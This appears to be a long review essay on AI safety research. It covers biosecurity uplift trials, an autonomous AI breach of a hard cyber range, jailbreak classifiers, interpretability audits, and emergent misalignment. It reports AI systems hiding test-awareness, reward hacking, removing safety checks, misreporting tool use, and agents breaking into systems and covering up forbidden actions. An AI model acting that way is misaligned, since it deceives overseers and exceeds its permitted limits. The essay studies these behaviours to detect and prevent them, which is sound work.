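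Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process. The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without, though even this difference could be due to chance. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

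The trial was too small to show that models added nothing. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result for the core tasks could mean anything from a large drop in success to an uplift of 2.62. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a tenfold uplift from mid-2025 models very unlikely, at least for novices.

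For biology tasks done on a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

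A common explanation for the gap between these results is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts of the laboratory trial and offers a simpler explanation, that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 did better. Another paper from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak form of protection. The finding about wrong advice worries me more than the argument about skill, because a shortage of practical skill might persist for years, while developers are already working hard to make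 their models' advice more accurate.

Trials of novices may also miss the people who matter most, those with some university training in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that these people could gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can spot bad answers.

The marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. Most trials compare a model with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam, a model from Reflection, with its rival Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to measure how much risk one more release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing.

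### The cyber test of December 2026

In computer security, acting on a model's advice doesn't require a laboratory, and a model can carry out an attack itself. AISI tests this ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older range, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

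AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with help from a security firm. Its designers followed many of the usual recommendations for protecting a network and left no deliberate way in. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

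| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

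AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. A real company might notice an intruder within fifteen hours. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78 per cent, but we can't tell from one network how it would do on others.

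The test also wasn't an uplift trial, because no human team attacked the same network without a model. This gap matters less here than in biology, because if a model needs no help, someone with no skill can in principle do whatever the model can, for a median price of $168. The same ability would make a model harder to contain if it acted against its developers' wishes, so this evidence is relevant to loss of control as well as misuse.

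### When developers strengthen their safeguards

Large developers have published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that specify which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic turned on its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons risk, but it could no longer rule it out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several uplift trials. Those from 2024 found no significant effect, while a later one found an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but without the stronger protections.

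A month later Hong and colleagues began their laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, and found no significant gain. This doesn't show that Anthropic acted too soon, because a trial that takes eight weeks, and months more to analyse, will usually be out of date before a company can use it. A company that acts while in doubt will sometimes protect a model that didn't need it, but that is a minor drawback if the protection blocks only one conversation in 2,000.

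OpenAI reasoned in the same way about hacking. A model reaches the "Critical" level in its framework if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI wrote that early test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out this level, and it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. It rated the model Critical at launch. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and published its results on 1 December. According to Constantin, AISI said the results support the rating.

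### Is this work for existential-safety researchers?

Some existential-safety researchers would put little of their effort into jailbreaks because they expect companies to pay for the work anyway. Critch's low score for robustness rested largely on this reasoning. Companies do pay for such work. Anthropic, for example, ran the bounty, built the classifiers and found a way to run them cheaply.

Companies have less commercial incentive to prevent rare disasters than everyday embarrassments, though. A company loses a customer when its filter wrongly refuses a request, but if the filter fails and someone releases a virus, nearly all the victims are people who have no dealings with the company. Sharma and colleagues did their work to meet commitments in Anthropic's own safety framework, which suggests that customer demand wasn't the main reason for it. Jan Leike, a senior researcher on both classifier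 papers, had also worked on the 2017 study of human preferences, with the aim of advancing long-run alignment.

People who consider blocking dangerous requests central point to the damage that a single successful attack could do. Sharma and colleagues believe that preventing universal jailbreaks would greatly reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction once models are capable enough to make that risk substantial. Humanity would probably recover from most mass-casualty attacks, catastrophic as they would be, so people who count only extinction have reason to put loss of control first. That reason is much weaker for anyone who thinks an engineered pandemic could end civilisation.

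There is some evidence that classifiers will keep working on stronger models. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resist attacks better, so developers can scale up the classifier along with the model it guards. They also suggest that a new constitution could cover other dangers, including misaligned behaviour by the model. Catching misaligned behaviour would be harder, because a model far more capable than its classifier might find ways to hide what it was doing.

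Classifiers add nothing to what a model can do, which counts in their favor on differential progress. But Critch's objection to reliability research, that it brings releases forward, also applies to classifiers, because Sharma and colleagues say they want safeguards to allow the wide release of models with advanced scientific abilities.

### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this effort is misdirected. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they compare making a model nobody can misuse to making a computer nobody can use for bad things. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put most defences where the harm happens, such as in the filters email providers already use to catch fraud.

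The Anthropic results partly support them. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, refusal training cut the success rate of attacks only from about 16 to 14 per cent, while adding the two classifiers cut it to 0.5 per cent. Nearly all the protection came from outside the model, but the developer still provided it, and it worked by examining what the model wrote.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe replies that some protections make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. That seems right to me, and the best place depends on the harm. Email providers see billions of fraudulent messages and can learn from their mistakes, but nobody can learn to stop engineered pandemics that way. In biology, the main downstream defence is the screening of orders by companies that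 sell synthetic DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert at evading such screening. If a model can weaken a downstream defence, its developer has a reason to add another one upstream.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is strongest for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Whoever downloads one can run it without classifiers or account monitoring, and can remove its refusal training with a little fine-tuning. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that it worked, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

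Safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public only until an open model can do the same things. In July 2026 AISI found that, on cyber tasks, the leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, an open model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities will appear between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in 2026, so the wait could be longer.

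A delay of a few months helps if people use it to strengthen their defences. Companies can repair their networks in that time, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their defences now. Stockpiling vaccines or getting every DNA seller to screen its orders would take far longer, so a few months would do less to protect people from a biological attack.

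## Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability research made up more than a third of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, and the probe in Anthropic's newest jailbreak defence came out of it. People want to look inside a model for two different reasons. One is to explain a decision to the person it affects, and the other is to find goals or knowledge that the model's answers don't reveal.

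### Two kinds of explanation

When a bank's program turns down a loan application, the applicant can't do much about it without knowing why. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. If the bank says that £3,000 less debt would have been enough, the applicant can check the debt figure, correct it, or argue that it shouldn't count. Much early work on explaining AI decisions aimed to give people reasons they could use in this way. Such an explanation has to be true of the program and usable by an ordinary person, which rules out both a printout of every weight in the network and a readable but false account made up afterwards.

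Existential-safety researchers want to catch a model that behaves well only while people are testing it. Such a model would give the same answers in tests as a trustworthy one, so more tests of the same kind won't tell them apart. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that people need to understand how AI systems work before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful, and he considers the present lack of understanding almost unprecedented in the history of technology. In this research, the explanation of a model's workings is for a developer who has the weights and perhaps several weeks to study them, and who mainly needs to know whether to release the model.

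The two aims overlap when a model gives false reasons for its decisions. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like an explanation. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models screening job applicants gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that depended on race and gender. A rejected applicant would learn nothing useful from those reasons, and a safety team that relied on written reasoning to spot deception would have the same problem.

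### Linear probes

As a language model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an *activation*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. They collect activations from, say, harmful and harmless prompts, and look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups:

P(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w contains one weight for each number in h, b sets the cut-off, and σ is the same function that preference training uses to turn a difference in rewards into a probability.

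Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The direction from the harmless average to the harmful one is (0.8, 0.6), and the simplest probe uses these numbers as its weights. Harmful prompts then score 5 on average and harmless ones 0, so a sensible cut-off is 2.5. A new prompt with activation (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0. This is 0.5 above the cut-off, so the estimated chance that the prompt is harmful is σ(0.5), or 62 per cent.

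Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already produced. Their main drawback is that someone has to know what to look for and supply labelled examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do without the labels. The theory behind them is that a network has more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so each number plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of *features* from a very long list. Only a few features are active for any one token. It first computes how strongly each feature is present and then tries to rebuild the activation:

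f = ReLU(W·h + c)

ĥ = D·f + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the columns of D are the directions of the features, and c and d are constants that the autoencoder learns. Training lowers this loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose the activation is again (4, 3), and feature A points along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly with A at strength 4 and B at strength 3, or with C alone at strength 5. If λ is 1, the loss is 7 for A and B but 5 for C, so training favours the single feature. Reducing C's strength to 4.5 lowers the loss further, to 4.75, because it adds a squared error of only 0.25. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder understate how strongly a feature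 is present. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the design to reduce such side effects.

Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the text that activates it most. If C is active on questions about picking locks and stealing passwords, they might label it "illegal requests". But nothing in the loss guarantees that the model itself uses this concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four designs they tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. A good reconstruction score therefore appears to be poor evidence that the features are the right ones.

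### Simple probes did better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical safety task. They tried to tell from the activations of a model called Gemma 2 whether a user's prompt asked for something harmful. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up on coincidental patterns in the training data.

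The training set had 4,046 prompts. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and used other harmful-looking text in innocent requests, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that hadn't appeared in training.

The researchers measured the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For a plain linear probe, this was a nearly perfect 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One based on about 20 features fit the data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. When they trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals,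 its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

The autoencoders helped the team find a flaw in the dataset. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts simply detected question marks. It separated them because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set was all instructions. The team corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also expose such flaws, and that autoencoders rarely beat ordinary probes.

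Smith's team cut back its work on autoencoders after these and other disappointing results. This is reasonable, though the task suited probes because examples of harmful requests are easy to collect. Autoencoders were originally attractive because they might reveal things nobody had thought to label, and comparing the two methods on a labelled concept does little to test that.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

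Karvonen and Marks also used a direction to change a model's behaviour. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector and varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most bias. Karvonen and Marks kept that instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10 per cent. With these details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, despite the instruction not to discriminate. Where there was bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

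Even when résumés were anonymous, some models became biased if a résumé mentioned membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, instead of one at Georgetown or Emory.

Their remedy has four steps, which they apply at every layer of the network:

1. Average the activations for each group, using a separate set of invented scenarios.
2. Take the difference between the averages as the direction for race or gender, after rescaling each number by how much it normally varies.
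3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model runs, move each activation to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it alone.

In the two-number example, the activation (3, 1) scores 3.0 and the midpoint is 2.5. Subtracting 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) gives (2.6, 0.7), which scores exactly 2.5. Moving activations to zero instead of the midpoint is simpler, but it damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

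The bias fell below 1 per cent in most cases and below 2.5 per cent in all of them, including the college test. Scores on a general knowledge exam dropped by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7 points for Gemma 3. Directions taken from invented scenarios worked on real résumés, whereas prompts written to prevent bias had failed when the setting changed in this way. The method needs access to the weights, so an employer who rents a closed model can't use it unless the developer offers it.

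Marks works at Anthropic, and existential safety researchers have put a lot of effort into finding such directions for honesty and refusal. But Karvonen and Marks trace their method partly to earlier research on erasing protected attributes, such as gender, from language systems, so ideas have moved in both directions between safety and AI ethics. The method makes the decisions more even but doesn't give rejected applicants an explanation, so it serves only one of the ethicists' purposes.

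### Searching for hidden aims

Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it. Anthropic did this in 2025, when teams of people searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. More recently, the company has given similar work to AI agents.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for such audits, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, agents with this tool did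 better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

However, the training does not reward descriptions for being true, so two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

They also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6, a model with no planted flaw, before Anthropic released it. In some tests the descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. An earlier audit, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), shows why this matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of Anthropic's alignment tests, a surprising improvement, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers found a direction in its activations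 that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The true rate could be somewhat different, since editing the activations can have other effects, but the original result of zero was clearly misleading.

### Practical tasks or basic research

Much of the field began with a more ambitious plan, to reverse-engineer a whole network as a programmer might reverse-engineer software. Nanda and colleagues explain why Google DeepMind's team no longer makes this its main goal. The team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders by the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity, but found it hard to say how much a better score mattered. It now starts with a *proxy task*, a measurable problem chosen because success on it would persuade the team that it was closer to making advanced AI safe. Nanda and colleagues' model example is detecting Sonnet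 4.5's awareness that it is being tested.

In the comments, one researcher objected that this sort of planning steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter answered that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity also produced the AI systems people now worry about.

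Later basic research may reopen the question. Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that the field misread such cases, some of which he had helped to discover. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

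If Cammarata is right, researchers have spent years trying to separate functions that were already separate. Autoencoders' failures on practical tasks had earlier suggested that the method was missing something, but didn't show what. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how different two uses must be to count as separate functions. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the findings apply to those laboratories' private models. Knowing what each neuron does also wouldn't necessarily show what the whole model is trying to achieve.

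Anthropic has also moved towards more practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work and now favours research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic science on how models think and how training generalises.

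Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. One is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Good behaviour in tested situations is then weak evidence about other situations, so developers have more reason to look at what the training changed inside the model.

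### Flaws that nobody planted

Audits of planted flaws are easy to score because the answer is known, but the flaws may be too easy to find. Researchers usually plant a flaw with brief extra training, so they can compare the model before and after. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) describes using such a comparison to find features linked to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely. If a flaw developed gradually over months of training, there would be no clear earlier version of the model to compare with.

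The difference matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and that its audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 80 per cent of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

If the audit catches 80 per cent of planted aims but only 20 per cent of natural ones, there is still a 17 per cent chance that a model that passes has a natural one. A developer who knew only the 80 per cent figure would be far too confident. Neel Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), makes the same point without numbers. He is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but "failure to do so tells us little".

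The Sonnet 4.5 audit is some evidence that these methods can help with flaws nobody planted. But the researchers had a clue, a score of zero that looked too good, and they knew what to search for. Stronger models may give fewer clues. A probe for deception needs examples of deception, and the available ones come from today's models, often in staged situations. If developers also train a model to avoid setting off the probe, it may learn to deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops, and that the limits of many of them are still poorly understood.

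Sometimes nobody examines a model's internal workings at all. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026, outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and couldn't question the main model involved. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their 91-page report doesn't contain the word "activation".

### Whether companies will do this work anyway

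Critch's forecast that interpretability would become much less neglected by 2030 seems to be coming true. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Companies have ordinary reasons to want interpretability tools. Engineers can use them to find out why a product fails, and an employer facing a discrimination claim would like to be able to show that race played no part in a decision. Cammarata found that changes meant to help networks learn better had accidentally made them easier to understand.

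Companies still have less reason to pay for audits that might delay a release, though Anthropic does run some. A donor could therefore add something by funding independent measurements of how often audits miss flaws that arose on their own. Outside researchers would need access to the strongest models' activations, which the companies control.

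## Narrow training flaws that change a model's wider behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a flaw that a developer could introduce by accident, unlike the flaws that researchers usually plant on purpose to practise auditing. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers from Truthful AI in Berkeley and several other institutions reported the effect in February 2025, and it surprised them. Both the mainstream and existential safety communities took an interest. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models learned of a new way for a safe product to go wrong, and people worried about loss of control gained new evidence about how a model's character forms.

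### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The requests were ordinary, such as writing a function that copies a file, and never mentioned security. Every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. On new tasks, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as one would expect.

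But the model had also changed in conversation, where it asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave blatantly harmful advice. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harmfulness and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. After the training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, up from zero. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models barely showed the effect.

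Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the data. Numbers like 666 and 911 came up often in the roughly 15,000 sequences that resulted. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on them, mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The effect also differs from an ordinary loss of safety training. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did so but weren't hostile elsewhere, while the insecure-code models mostly still refused harmful requests and gave their bad answers to harmless questions.

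### The same code with a different request

In the most informative control, models were trained to answer with the same insecure programs, but the user asked for a security hole and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. These models showed no similar misalignment.

Training on flawed code changed the model's wider behaviour less when the user had requested the flaws. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions, rather than on flawed code simply damaging the network. Someone who adds a security flaw to a stranger's program without telling them may well mean harm, whereas someone who writes one at a teacher's request is being helpful.

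A toy calculation shows how much the request could matter. Suppose the network treats each answer as the work of either a hostile programmer or a helpful one. After n answers:

odds of hostile = starting odds × (p_hostile / p_helpful)ⁿ

Here p_hostile and p_helpful are the probabilities that a hostile and a helpful programmer would give such an answer. Suppose the starting odds of a hostile author are 1 to 99, and that hostile programmers leave a security hole in 80 per cent of programs and helpful ones in 10 per cent. The ratio p_hostile/p_helpful is then 8, so three insecure programs multiply the odds by 8³ = 512 and raise the chance of a hostile author from 1 to 84 per cent. If the user asked for the hole, both programmers would supply it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally work this way, and the calculation leaves out careless programmers, who are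 arguably the most likely explanation for bad code.

A later result complicates this control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the requested version and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they added a note saying that the user was preparing material for a class and had a legitimate purpose, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and it had little effect on GPT-4o. A legitimate request still makes a large difference, but in at least one model it seems to have hidden some of the misalignment.

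### The "toxic persona"

The toy calculation assumes that the network already has some notion of a hostile author. OpenAI's researchers found evidence that it does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned. They then looked for the cause in four steps:

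1. They recorded the model's activations on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features and picked 1,000 candidates from those that had become more active.
3. They added each candidate to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the promising ones from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away.
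4. They read the text on which the ten most effective features were most active.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the "toxic persona" because it responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a network to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can make that advice more likely by strengthening one of these characters, which then also affects answers on other topics. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for wrong answers.

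Autoencoders did better here than on harmful prompts, where simple probes outperformed them, though the team already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out. The feature could also work as an early warning. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while tests didn't detect misalignment until the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

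The term "persona" is still a simplification. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on open models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation grew, and features for refusal and empathy shrank. But the majority of the 200 features that changed most in each direction had no obvious connection to alignment.

### When a model learns to cheat

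*Reward hacking* means passing a task's check without doing the task. It is a more likely source of trouble than training on thousands of security holes, which no company would deliberately do to its main product. For example, if a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the check runs the program on three lists, the model can write one that just returns those three answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer a matter of isolated bugs, because large models can reason about how people evaluate them.

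Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves in other ways. During reinforcement learning, one of their models, from the o3-mini family, learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of programming tasks because its grader failed to detect the cheating. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, which checks for malice. Compared with a version that had a stricter grader, however, it more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task, and the main test would not have detected either behaviour.

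In November 2025 Anthropic published a more realistic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the models learned to cheat in the sort of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its products, and became misaligned on other tests. Anthropic then gave them ordinary safety training based on human feedback, and the misalignment disappeared on chat-like questions. But up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests with agentic tasks, where the model acts and doesn't just talk, so a developer who tested only conversation would have missed it.

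*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the basic result with an open-source setup, so it doesn't depend on one company's private training.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

One remedy is to write checks that a model can't cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* confirms that this reduces misalignment, but developers won't find every loophole. MacDiarmid's team also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then leaving that permission out once training is over. This cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

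Researchers have proposed two explanations for why it works, and both may be right. MacDiarmid's team suggests that pretraining text links cheating with bad character, and that permission breaks the link, much as a legitimate request does for insecure code. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose that permission leaves the model less to learn. Suppose the reward pushes a model to cheat on 80 per cent of tasks. If it begins at 5 per cent, training has to raise its tendency to cheat by 75 percentage points, and some of that change may carry over to its other behaviour. If permission alone gets it to 70 per cent, training has to add only 10 points. On this explanation, instructions that bring out more of the bad behaviour before training should leave less of it afterwards, and Wichers and colleagues found that they do. Developers can therefore compare instructions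 without training a model on each one.

Teaching the model different associations in advance doesn't seem to work as well. *Shallow Beliefs* tried this by training a model on invented documents. The model appeared to absorb the new belief, but learning to cheat made it misaligned anyway. The same technique did create an association the model hadn't had before, so the difficulty seems to be in replacing an old one.

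### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, had noticed that inoculation did not remove the unwanted behaviour. A model that behaved well by default became misaligned again if its instructions mentioned writing insecure code, or even secure code. Dubiński and colleagues studied this in the strongest follow-up of 2026. They tested several supposed remedies with the usual questions, then with questions that contained some reminder of the training data. The table shows three of their results for GPT-4o.

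| Training | Reminder in the question | Misaligned without reminder | Misaligned with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which 20% were poisoned fish dishes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Helpful chat mixed with 20% insecure code | Answer in the form of a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Answer in the form of a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

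The fish recipes are the clearest example. The model learned to give dangerous answers about fish and harmless ones otherwise, yet its bad answers to questions about a fishing trip weren't about food. The last row is much less worrying because only about one answer in 250 was still bad.

Innocent instructions could still trigger the unwanted behaviour in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten attempts, this kept the model from identifying as Hitler by default. But it often still identified as Hitler when told to be funny while roleplaying, and sometimes when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

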